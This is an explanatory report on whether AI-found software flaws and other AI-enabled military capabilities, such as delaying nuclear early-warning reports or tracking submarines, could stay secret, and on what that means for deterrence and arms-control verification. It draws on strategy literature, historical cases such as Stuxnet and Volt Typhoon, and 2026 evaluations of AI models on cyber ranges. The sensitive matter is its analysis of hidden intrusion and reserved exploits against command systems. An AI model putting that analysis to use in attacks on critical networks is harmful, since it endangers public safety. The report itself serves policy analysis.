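# Could AI-driven military capabilities stay hidden until they are used? Consequences for deterrence and verification

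## What does it mean to hide a military capability, and why does deterrence depend on what the other side knows?

A clandestine capability is a military capability that loses much of its value once the opponent learns of it. Most weapons still work after the enemy learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts a tank with the alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea knew which flaws those efforts exploit, it could fix them and leave little or nothing of the capability. States kept such secrets long before artificial intelligence (AI). AI matters because much of the work behind a clandestine capability is searching, for example for a flaw in software or for the faint trace of a submarine in sensor data, and AI systems are getting better at searching.

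Suppose that state A uses an AI system to look for weaknesses in state B's early-warning network, the satellites, radars and computers that would report a nuclear attack. The AI finds a way to delay the network's reports by ten minutes, and A keeps this secret. B's officers run their usual exercises and see nothing wrong. B's leaders still trust that no one would dare to attack them, and they spend no money on repairs because they don't know that anything needs repair. B may never learn of the method unless A uses it, in which case B will learn of it during the attack.

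The case is fictional, but specialists discuss its central step. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems. He suggested that they might delay a response, giving the attacker more time to track submarines and mobile missile launchers. He also stressed how uncertain any such estimate is.

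### What state B relies on

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring too much harm in return. Strategists call the first kind deterrence by denial, and an example is a fortified border that an invader cannot expect to cross. They call the second kind deterrence by punishment, and its extreme case is the threat to destroy the attacker's cities. Nuclear deterrence between large powers rests mostly on punishment, since missile defences would do poorly against a large salvo. Both kinds depend on what the attacker expects, so the defender's real strength deters an attack only to the extent that it shapes those expectations.

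A threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker who can remove the means of carrying it out. This is why a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, is important. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, calls it the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) sums up the reasoning behind it: neither side could win a nuclear war, so neither should start one. States protect the capability in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, Britain puts all of its weapons on submarines, and Russia and China also move some of theirs on trucks.

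A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. Strategists call a perfect one a "splendid first strike". Lalwani writes that a state could also undo an opponent's second-strike capability by disabling the networks through which the opponent's leaders order retaliation, or by building a missile defence good enough to stop the retaliatory missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could destroy command centres especially quickly.

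State A's method works against nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects attack and orders nuclear use. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, writes that the American system has to detect an attack clearly and in time, bring the president and senior advisers into a conference, transmit an authenticated order to the forces, and keep control of the forces that survive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) adds the competing duty of preventing unauthorized or accidental launches. A state that fears losing warning time therefore cannot simply make its forces faster to launch, because that would increase the risk of such launches.

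A ten-minute delay in sensor reports matters because of launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it this way during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Land-based missiles take a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In a US timetable from Global Zero (2020), a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, ground radars detect the missiles 10 to 15 minutes into the attack, the president deliberates until about minute 17, and the launch order goes out between minutes 18 and 20. If the sensor reports came ten minutes later and nothing else changed, the order would go out at minute 28 at the earliest. An analysis in War on the Rocks allows another five minutes for the launch sequence, and by then the first warheads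 would have landed.

China is building a posture of this kind. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's latest report on the Chinese military, China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an incoming long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* finds Chinese interest in fusing data from different kinds of sensor, and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. It argues that both undermine the older safeguard of waiting until two independent kinds of sensor agree. A fused system could also be a more convenient target, because one software flaw might affect the reports of every sensor that feeds it.

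Officials doubted warning systems long before anyone worried about AI. National Security Archive documents show that in 1979 William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, wanted to cancel the option of launching under attack because he thought the sensors could not reliably establish that American missiles were under attack. That November, the North American air defence command received a false warning of the kind critics feared. Odom was concerned about accidental errors, but his objection is stronger if an opponent can cause them deliberately.

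Still, a delay alone would not disarm every state. The War on the Rocks analysis cites simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. Submarines at sea don't need to fire before the warheads arrive, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The method would harm B most if B kept a small number of missiles in fixed silos, or if A used it as one part of a larger attack.

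### Four things a state can hide

The phrase "hidden capability" covers at least four different secrets, and A could keep any one of them while giving away the others.

| What A may hide | In the example | What B could do if it found out |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI system exists | A has a model strong enough to study B's network | Suspect a great deal, repair nothing in particular |
| What the system can do | The model is good at finding flaws in warning software | Review every system of that type |
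| What A has made with it | A working method of delaying the reports | Close that one flaw |
| Whether the product is already in place | The code sits inside B's network and waits for a command | Remove it, and ask whether A is preparing for war |

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, takes a great deal of compute (the processing power used to train or run AI systems) to train, and its developer may well advertise it. B can know the model by name and read its published test scores, but these will not show whether A's military has used the model to look for flaws in B's radars. Suppose it has, and the model has found a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The resulting exploit, the code or technique that uses the flaw, may be no larger than an ordinary computer file. B would know that the model exists but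 not that it had found the flaw or that A had the exploit.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that if AI suddenly let a state make far better use of the signals and images its intelligence agencies already collect, rivals might not know. He contrasts this with filling the ocean with underwater sensors or building a large missile defence, which are physical changes that rivals can see and respond to. His account suggests that capabilities are most likely to stay secret when they need no new hardware.

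The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a precedent for knowing that a capability exists without knowing its details. *Invisible Stop Signs* (2021), a study of secrecy and deterrence by Major John LaMonica for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies (CSDS), describes the case. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended an immediate invasion of Cuba on 19 October, they knew that Soviet missiles were on the island and knew some of the sites. They did not know that nuclear warheads had also arrived, or that eight of the missiles would be ready to fire by the next day.

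B might also discover an attack without learning about the capability behind it. Its engineers might find hostile code in a warning computer, delete it, and never learn that an AI system had found the flaw it exploited, or that the same system had found thirty more. The repair would work, but the confidence B drew from it might be unwarranted.

This complicates verification, the agreed process for judging whether other parties are keeping an agreement. Arms control has long relied on national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, used to monitor others without their cooperation. These suit objects such as silos and bombers, because an inspector can learn most of what they want to know by seeing them, but much less can be learned by seeing a data centre, which looks the same whether its computers are translating documents or probing B's radar software.

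### The doomsday machine

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* is the standard illustration of how secrecy undermines deterrence. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will automatically wipe out life on the planet in response to any American nuclear attack. The Soviet ambassador reveals that the machine exists only after a rogue American general has ordered such an attack. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that keeping the device secret defeats its purpose. Green and Long describe the machine as militarily effective, since it guarantees retaliation, but politically useless, since nobody knew to fear it.

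On 27 October 1962, in the same month as the debate over invading Cuba, American ships used practice depth charges and hand grenades to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a 15-kiloton nuclear torpedo that had been loaded in strict secrecy. The US Navy assumed that submarines of that class had no nuclear weapons, so the torpedo did nothing to restrain the Americans. According to LaMonica's CSDS paper, the captain meant to prepare the torpedo for launch, but a senior officer on board talked him out of it.

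Revealing everything about a capability can help an enemy defeat it. France let the characteristics of the Maginot Line, its chain of forts along the German border, become widely known, including that the line stopped at Belgium. In 1940 the German army went through Belgium. Iraq bought its air defence network from foreign companies before the 1991 Gulf War, and American planners used what they could learn about its layout to plan the attacks that broke it up.

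LaMonica compared seven cases and found that deterrence worked best where the owner revealed a weapon's existence, presence and purpose but hid the details. North Korea, for instance, announces its nuclear tests but conceals where the warheads are. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is weak. One author assigned all the ratings by judgement, the text and the table are inconsistent about how secret the Cuban missiles were, and nobody can show that North Korea's warheads deterred its enemies.

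An opponent also needs time to counter a capability it knows about, and the amount varies enormously. B might patch a flaw in a computer within days, but redesigning a submarine would take far longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the newest American class of missile submarine. Formal construction of the first boat began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI exposed a weakness in a submarine design like this, A might lose rather little if B found out, because B could not fix it quickly.

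### Hidden retaliation and hidden disarming power

Strangelove's complaint is about a means of retaliation that was kept secret. His advice to announce it would ruin A's delaying method, which is a means of disarming the other side. Green and Long observe that the doomsday machine did not need secrecy to function. The Soviet government could have corrected its mistake by announcing the machine, which would have worked just as well afterward. A's method stops working once B understands it, so A has a standing reason to say nothing. The theory of revealing and concealing deals with when that reason is outweighed.

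Owners of retaliatory forces also keep secrets, but of a different kind. A navy wants its rivals to know that its missile submarines are at sea, but not where they are. The Reagan administration took a similar approach to launch on warning. Its directive in the National Security Archive collection ruled out relying irrevocably on launch on warning, but required that Soviet planners remain strongly uncertain about how the United States would respond. This uncertainty was meant to make an attack less attractive, whereas A's silence is meant to keep B from feeling threatened.

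The two cases also differ in which side is ignorant. In the film, the attacker underestimates the response and does something it would have avoided had it known more. In the early-warning case, the attacker, A, knows more than B does. Because deterrence depends on what the attacker expects, B's deterrent weakens once A's leaders trust their method, without B doing anything or knowing about it. B may keep refusing concessions and making promises to allies based on a threat that A no longer believes, which can seriously affect bargaining even when war is far off.

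However, leaders may not trust a secret capability enough to rely on it. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept a report from advisers that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. Winter-Levy adds that A could not test its malware on B's actual network, since the test might look like the start of an attack. If a state's leaders have little faith in its secret capability, most of deterrence remains intact. Such a capability also falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position.

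B can use AI too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that the technology could improve cybersecurity, though it also warns of new threats to command and control. B's own system might find the flaw during a routine review and fix it. B would not know that anyone had held an exploit, and A, unaware of the fix, might keep relying on a method that no longer worked. If B does not find the flaw, it cannot conclude from the absence of warnings and attacks that its deterrent is sound, because it would see the same thing if A had secretly compromised it.

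## When do states keep a military advantage secret, and when do they show it?

State A would lose its way of delaying warning reports if it revealed the method, but if A keeps it secret, it gains little from this advantage unless there is a war. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, try to explain which of these losses a state will accept.

*Conceal or Reveal* starts with what A would gain and lose by showing its method. Once B knows that its warning network is weak, it may become more cautious, which is a political gain for A, but it will also start on repairs, which is a military loss. Most earlier scholars concluded that states have few reasons to signal a clandestine capability. The paper qualifies this conclusion for long rivalries in peacetime. In a war, A may need its method within days, so giving it away is a serious loss. In a rivalry that lasts for decades, A may never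 fight B, and influence is most of what it can hope to gain from the method. Holmes (2020), a strategist at the US Naval War College, writes in *Article Review 145* that the audience includes A's own public, its allies and the countries it would like as allies, since people tend to side with likely winners.

Within such a rivalry, Green and Long expect two variables to guide the choice. One is the capability's uniqueness, meaning how hard it would be for its owner to replace, not whether anyone else has it. The other is the opponent's expected responsiveness, meaning how quickly, cheaply and competently it would develop a countermeasure.

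In their 2017 essay, Green and Long gave extreme examples of secrecy and disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command networks, including those for nuclear forces. The programme would have been very valuable in a war, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the Americans kept it secret. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The ability to intercept those voice channels was useful but not special. New codes and procedures would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist a major overhaul.

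| | B can counter it quickly and cheaply | B will counter it slowly or badly |
|---|---|---|
| A could not replace it | Conceal (Canopy Wing) | The variables conflict (submarine tracking) |
| A could replace it | The variables conflict (one software exploit among many) | Show (the 1983 radio intercepts) |

Where the variables conflict, the choice depends on how much A expects to gain politically, and reasonable officials could disagree about it.

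If states do choose this way, B sees a skewed sample of A's capabilities. A shows the ones it could lose without much harm or that B can do little to counter. B therefore learns least about those of its own weaknesses that it could have fixed most easily.

### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A might try to avoid the trade-off by telling B that it can delay the warning reports but not explaining how. Green and Long expect B to dismiss such a claim as a bluff. A demonstration would be more convincing, but B's engineers could study it.

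Holmes thinks the choice is less stark for many weapons, because a state can prove what it can do while hiding the equipment that does it. A navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the technical data on the missile and its sensors secret.

The United States apparently did something similar with stealth aircraft, which return very little of a radar's signal. French intelligence had obtained a dossier on what the KGB was collecting about Western technology, and American agencies allegedly used it to feed the Soviets false details about stealth. Soviet planners still learned that stealth was real. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it, and Green and Long take this as a sign that partial revelation had worked, at least until then. But there is little evidence that the deception contributed. In *Selective Disclosure*, a report for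 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Mahnken (2020) cites a 1985 American intelligence estimate that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least another decade because of poor sensors, the enormous cost of replacing equipment, and a slow research system. The Soviets might therefore have had no counter to stealth in 1988 even without the deception.

Secrecy also causes problems inside the state that keeps it. Holmes warns that weapons tend to disappoint when their users never practise with them under realistic conditions. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early French machine gun of the 1860s. It was developed in such secrecy that the army had few chances to work out how to use it, and it made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which many players lack clearance for the secret programmes,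 so organisers ask them to trust that some capability exists and will work. One participant called this "magic pixie dust". A's exploit would be cheap to store, but A's commanders would also struggle to plan around something few of them had heard of.

### Tracking Soviet missile submarines

Green and Long test their theory on the American effort to find Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. The US Navy relied heavily on passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. Nuclear submarines turned out to be easier to hear than diesel submarines running on battery, which are very quiet. According to a history from the Naval Submarine League, American forces found in early exercises that they could track their own first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, by listening for machinery such as its pumps.

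According to Green and Long, the United States was highly successful at tracking Soviet missile submarines during the 1960s, and its leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviets would make their boats quieter. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines that carried them had to come fairly close to American shores. In 1969 the Soviet Union began to deploy the new Yankee class in large numbers. Cote (2019) writes that many observers assumed the Soviets now had "assured destruction", a second-strike capability large enough to destroy American cities. Given the American success at tracking, these observers may have overestimated the Soviet force. Secrecy had a political disadvantage for the United States, since Soviet leaders could claim the status that went with a secure retaliatory force.

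American officials were much more open about their aims. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) reviewed their statements about Soviet missile submarines (SSBNs). It concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from these statements that American forces would hunt the submarines in a war, and argued that the Soviets must have long expected this. So Moscow could know that the US Navy meant to hunt its missile submarines without knowing how often the Navy was succeeding.

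A spy ring gave that secret away. The Soviets developed countermeasures, as American leaders had feared, and the United States needed years to recover even some of its tracking ability. Soviet commanders also moved their submarines to waters near home, where Soviet aircraft and surface ships could protect them. Longer-range missiles allowed the submarines to threaten the United States from there. Holmes attributes this retreat into "bastions" to improving Western tracking and to a long-standing Soviet preference for defence.

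*Conceal or Reveal* claims that the case confirms its predictions. The secrecy of the 1960s does fit them, because the tracking ability was hard to replace, leaders expected the Soviets to respond, and the response did serious damage once it came. But that damage followed from espionage, so it shows what the United States lost through exposure and gives little idea of what it would have gained from a deliberate announcement. The public statements after 1970 are also an imperfect example of signalling, since they mostly revealed an intention, which does not lose its value when the enemy learns of it.

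The Center for Global Security Research's *Clandestine Capabilities and Deterrence in World Politics* (2016), the notice for a seminar in which Long presented propositions on the subject, already used anti-submarine warfare as its main illustration. If the two scholars developed their theory with this case in mind, its fit with the case is weaker evidence than a fit with a case chosen afterwards. Mahnken also observes that governments often conceal things by default, through classification rules and routine, without anyone weighing the options. A navy that hid its submarine operations out of habit would have behaved much the same in the 1960s as one that had weighed the options.

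Holmes mainly criticizes Green and Long for saying little about the present. He asks what the United States should hide or disclose now that Russia is renewing its submarines, China is deploying its first serious missile submarine fleet and North Korea is experimenting with nuclear forces at sea.

### Stealth aircraft and a rigged missile test

Green and Long treat the opponent's response as a drawback of showing a capability, while Mahnken thinks it can be the purpose. He uses "selective disclosure" to mean revealing a capability to provoke a reaction, ideally one that wastes the opponent's money. For example, the Soviet Union had long spent heavily on air defense, so American strategists had reason to think that new bombers would lead it to spend more.

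A military advantage can become public gradually, as the F-117 stealth aircraft did. The American trade press reported on the research in 1975, within a year of the first studies. In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the United States was developing stealth technology. The F-117 entered service in October 1983. In 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger kept it out of a strike on Libya because he was reluctant to reveal that it existed. The Pentagon did not unveil it until November 1988. Twelve days later it displayed the larger B-2 stealth bomber, which had not yet flown. Secrecy had added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the B-2's cost.

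Mahnken reports that the Soviet military raised its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year after the F-117 entered service. This supports the idea that revealing a capability can lead a rival to spend more, but the aircraft was still officially secret for most of the period, and the Soviets were reacting to announcements, press reports and espionage.

Domestic politics strongly influenced the dates. Brown made his announcement during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The F-117 programme would also soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics with stealth, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the aircraft. Neither uniqueness nor responsiveness explains this timing. Outsiders may therefore misread A's military reasoning if they infer it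 from the date of an announcement.

The Homing Overlay Experiment was more dubious. Between February 1983 and June 1984, the United States ran four tests of an interceptor meant to hit an incoming warhead. The test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think it had hit. In the first three tests, the interceptor missed by too much for the deception to work. For the fourth, the directors removed the explosive but illuminated the target to help the interceptor's infrared sensors find it. The interceptor hit, and officials reported a success.

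The Defense Department dropped the deception programme partly because a bluff, if the Soviets discovered it, would have damaged the wider belief in American technical superiority. Mahnken argues that American technology still strongly impressed Soviet leaders. His evidence includes the recollections of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, but the words Mahnken quotes are about President Reagan's statement on missile defence. It is hard to tell how much the rigged test contributed.

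### Revealing a capability during a crisis

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu examine why a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis. They use historical cases and formal models, which represent a confrontation as a set of choices and payoffs for each side. They find that revealing a capability could make sense when doing so can substitute for direct military action, reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or compensate for weakness on the battlefield.

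Suppose states A and B confront each other over an island, and A has a new missile that B doesn't know about. A could reveal the missile instead of attacking B's ships. If both sides are raising the risk of war, each hoping the other will back down, A could reveal it early so that B backs down before an accident starts the fighting. If B has more ships near the island, A could reveal the missile to persuade B that this advantage is worth less than it seems.

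Mahnken is more doubtful that revealing a new weapon helps in a crisis. He thinks revelations work better in peacetime, because a new weapon is unlikely to override the political motives that brought two states to the edge of war.

The choice depends partly on how long the opponent needs to respond. In a two-week crisis, A would lose little by showing that it can track B's submarines, because B could not redesign them in that time. If A revealed a software exploit instead, B might well repair the software within two weeks, and A would lose the exploit before the crisis ended. B also has less time in a crisis to check whether A is bluffing, and it has strong reason to suspect that A is.

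### An exploit and a tracking method compared

Mahnken (2021), in an article also called *Selective Disclosure*, gives five criteria for deciding what to reveal: how quickly the opponent can counter the capability, how much effort this takes, how easily the owner can take the next step in the competition, how much importance the opponent attaches to the capability, and how the opponent's bureaucracy is likely to react. The first two correspond to Green and Long's responsiveness, and the third is close to uniqueness. Mahnken notes that states have guarded code-breaking and electronic warfare techniques especially closely because opponents can counter them quickly. An exploit against B's warning software belongs in the same group.

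AI could make such an exploit easier to replace. A human team that had spent two years finding one flaw would be very reluctant to give it up. If A's system has found thirty, A can reveal a minor one to prove how good the system is. It might instead publish a flaw in an unrelated civilian program, which would show the system's ability without exposing anything in B's network. That would still prompt B to review its own software. A could also lose much of its stock at once, because a similar AI system on B's side could find many of the thirty flaws in a single review.

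Rivals can also copy a capability instead of countering it. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), part of an exchange that includes Green and Long, discusses the spread of technology. The stealth programmes give some reason to worry about that spread. After Serbian air defences shot down an F-117 in 1999, Serbia reportedly gave pieces of the wreck to Russia, whose scientists are said to have used them to improve detection of stealth aircraft. With AI, a rival might not need wreckage, because the news that a certain kind of search has succeeded could be enough to persuade it to fund the same search.

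Fast imitation shortens the time for which A benefits from keeping its exploit secret. If A expects B to have an equally good system in six months, and to search its own network with it, then secrecy protects about six months of military value. A may prefer to get some political benefit from the exploit while it still works. But an announcement might make B search sooner, which matters most if B has not yet thought of searching and hardly at all if it has already begun. Fast imitation does not make the exploit less unique in Green and Long's sense, because a better model in B's hands gives A no new way to replace what it loses.

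A state can usually fix software faster than it can change a fleet, but how much faster depends on what it knows about the threat. Even if B's engineers know the exact flaw, installing a fix safely on computers that must watch for missiles around the clock could take longer than writing it. If they know only that A has found something, they have to search the whole network. If AI can find modern submarines at all, a method that relies on a physical trace such as machinery noise would be slow to counter, because B would have to modify or replace its submarines. But if A's AI system found them by learning their captains' habits, B could change the patrol routes as soon as it understood this, and the method would lose its value almost as quickly as a software exploit.

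A therefore has good reason to hide the flaw it exploits, even if it lets B know that its AI system is skilled at finding flaws. If A has only one exploit, as with the method of delaying B's sensor reports, A's position resembles the American position with Canopy Wing, and A would probably stay completely silent.

If A tracks submarines by their machinery noise, it can reveal its capability more safely. It could send B a list of the places where one of B's submarines had been on its last patrol. B would learn that the submarine was vulnerable, but not which sound had given it away, and a remedy might take years. According to Mahnken, a state can confidently disclose a capability that takes a long time to counter. He suggests that the United States might demonstrate an ability to threaten a competitor's nuclear forces and command networks, so that the competitor spends money on protecting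 them and has less for conventional forces. But such a disclosure would also help B restore its second-strike capability.

Quieter submarines take years to build, but American leaders in the 1960s still kept their ability to track submarines secret because they could not easily replace it. They were right to worry, since recovery took a long time after the spy ring exposed it. State A would have to make the same judgement. If it had several independent ways of finding submarines, it could risk revealing that one of them worked, but if they all depended on the same noise, State B's next class of submarine might defeat every one.

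## Could software flaws found by AI be stored in secret and used against an opponent's defences?

State A needs more than a flaw in B's software to delay B's warning reports. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which means working out how to take advantage of it. A also has to get into B's network, and if it wants to act at short notice, it has to stay there unnoticed.

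### What the victim could notice at each stage

If A has a copy of the software, it can use its own computers to search the code for flaws. A common operating system is easy to obtain, and B cannot notice the search. Software written specially for a warning network is much harder to obtain. A might have to steal it first, and B might detect the theft.

A can also develop the exploit at home and try it on a replica of B's equipment. B's network still shows nothing unusual.

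The first traces in B's own records appear when A enters the network, perhaps as a login at an odd hour or a connection between two computers that don't normally communicate. B's defenders have to pick these out from a great deal of ordinary activity.

If A then stays in the network, it has to avoid discovery for months or years. Security specialists call such an attacker an advanced persistent threat. *XAPT*, a paper on predicting the stages of these campaigns, cites a definition in which "persistent" means keeping access and evading detection for as long as the mission requires. Every software update, equipment replacement or audit is a chance for B to find A or unknowingly lock it out.

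When A uses its access, B sees the effect but may not recognise the cause. For example, B could mistake delayed sensor reports for an ordinary fault.

So A can hold a software weapon in reserve in two ways. It can keep the exploit on its own computers, where B has almost no chance of seeing it, but then A has to break in during a crisis, when B's defenders are most alert. Or it can enter B's network in peacetime and wait, which keeps the weapon ready to use but means B could discover the intrusion.

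### Stuxnet, North Korean missiles and Volt Typhoon

Stuxnet, a program that spread from computer to computer, temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It reached the plant's control network even though that network had no internet connection. According to Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, it used four zero-day exploits, concealed the damage from the plant's operators and went undetected for 17 months. It was discovered because the code escaped from the plant, and a Belarusian security company identified it in June 2010. Two years later the New York Times attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed Iran's programme by only about six months and write that Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months.

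It is much less certain that the United States sabotaged North Korean missiles. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that in 2014 President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. Officials call this approach "left of launch" because it comes before the launch on a left-to-right timeline. Many North Korean missiles did fail in the following years, but the newspaper acknowledged that bad manufacturing and incompetence could also explain the failures. North Korea then introduced missiles with a different engine and successfully tested two of intercontinental range in July 2017, so even if the United States had found a way into the earlier missiles, it did not stop the programme.

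The closest known precedent for access held in reserve is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft and several governments exposed in May 2023 and linked to the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because many of the targets had little value for espionage. China denied responsibility. The group mostly used stolen accounts and the networks' own administrative tools, so a state that wants hidden access does not always need a stock of secret flaws. Even if B fixed every flaw in its software, an intruder could still get in with a stolen password.

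An accident exposed Stuxnet, journalists reported the missile programme, and defenders found Volt Typhoon. These cases show that a state can hide its access for years, but how often states succeed is unknown because operations that nobody exposed cannot be counted. None of the three is known to have involved access to a nuclear warning network.

### What AI models could do by 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. The company claimed the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave about 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their software before others had similar models. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for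 about 150 more.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the first results, up to 22 May. By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings there as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent of those checked were real flaws, and the reviewers also rated 62 per cent as high or critical.

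These figures are the developer's own, and some specialists dispute what they mean. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic withholds the details. Epoch AI, using public evidence, found a clear jump in exploit development, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much of the rise in discovered flaws came from a better model and how much from the money spent on searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos.

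How long A can keep a flaw secret depends on which explanation is right. If only one model can find the flaw, whoever controls that model may keep it secret for a long time, but if several models can, B or the software's maker may soon find it too. More than 100 security specialists argued in a letter to the US government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

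The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack. It used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a long series of steps. One range represents a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version finished it in 6 of 10. That version also completed a second range, built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's lead was not large on this test.

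Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run real network. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether a model can take over a weak network, but very little about whether it can do so undetected, which is the ability a state most needs if it wants to hold access in reserve.

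In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. Its 2025 safety framework reserved the level for models that could find and exploit flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. This is a stronger claim than the AISI ranges can support, and the rating is the company's judgement about which safeguards its model needs rather than a public demonstration against a military network.

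### The tests on classified American systems

At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into" nearly all US classified systems in hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

The Economist published the remark on 14 June, and about a week later social media posts turned it into a claim that the model had hacked the NSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* reports that the Economist article's author publicly rejected this claim on 21 June and explained that the breach happened in an authorised internal test. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* likewise describes an exercise in which the NSA used Mythos to probe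 its own classified networks.

An American official then gave a more limited account, reported on 23 June in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The Next Web (2026) points out that this account depends on a single unnamed official. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell whether Warner's "broke into" or the official's "identified" is more accurate.

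Even Warner's version would not show that a foreign state could do the same. The owner of a classified network can give a model access, documentation and time that an attacker would have to obtain secretly. "Classified systems" is also a broad term, which could include office computers that handle secret documents as well as systems that control weapons. But the weaker version is still bad news for B, because it suggests that specialists spent years protecting important networks and missed flaws that a model could find in an afternoon.

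### Isolated networks and complex arsenals

Isolating a network makes it considerably harder to attack. When Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, the malicious code reached 30,000 workstations but not the company's critical infrastructure, which ran on separate networks. Natanz was isolated too, but Stuxnet's makers had detailed knowledge of the plant and found a way to get the code inside. AI might shorten the search for flaws in a similar operation, but it would help much less with obtaining rare military hardware to study or persuading a technician to carry malicious code into a bunker.

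B cannot realistically avoid the problem by proving that its warning and command systems contain no exploitable flaws, because an arsenal is too complex. Engineers can test only a small share of the situations that a large program may meet, so a program can pass every test and still contain flaws. Mathematical proof can give stronger assurance, but in practice it is feasible only for fairly small pieces of software, and it assumes that the hardware works as described and that engineers specified the right behaviour. An arsenal also includes radios, chips from many suppliers, maintenance laptops and people, and each update can introduce new mistakes.

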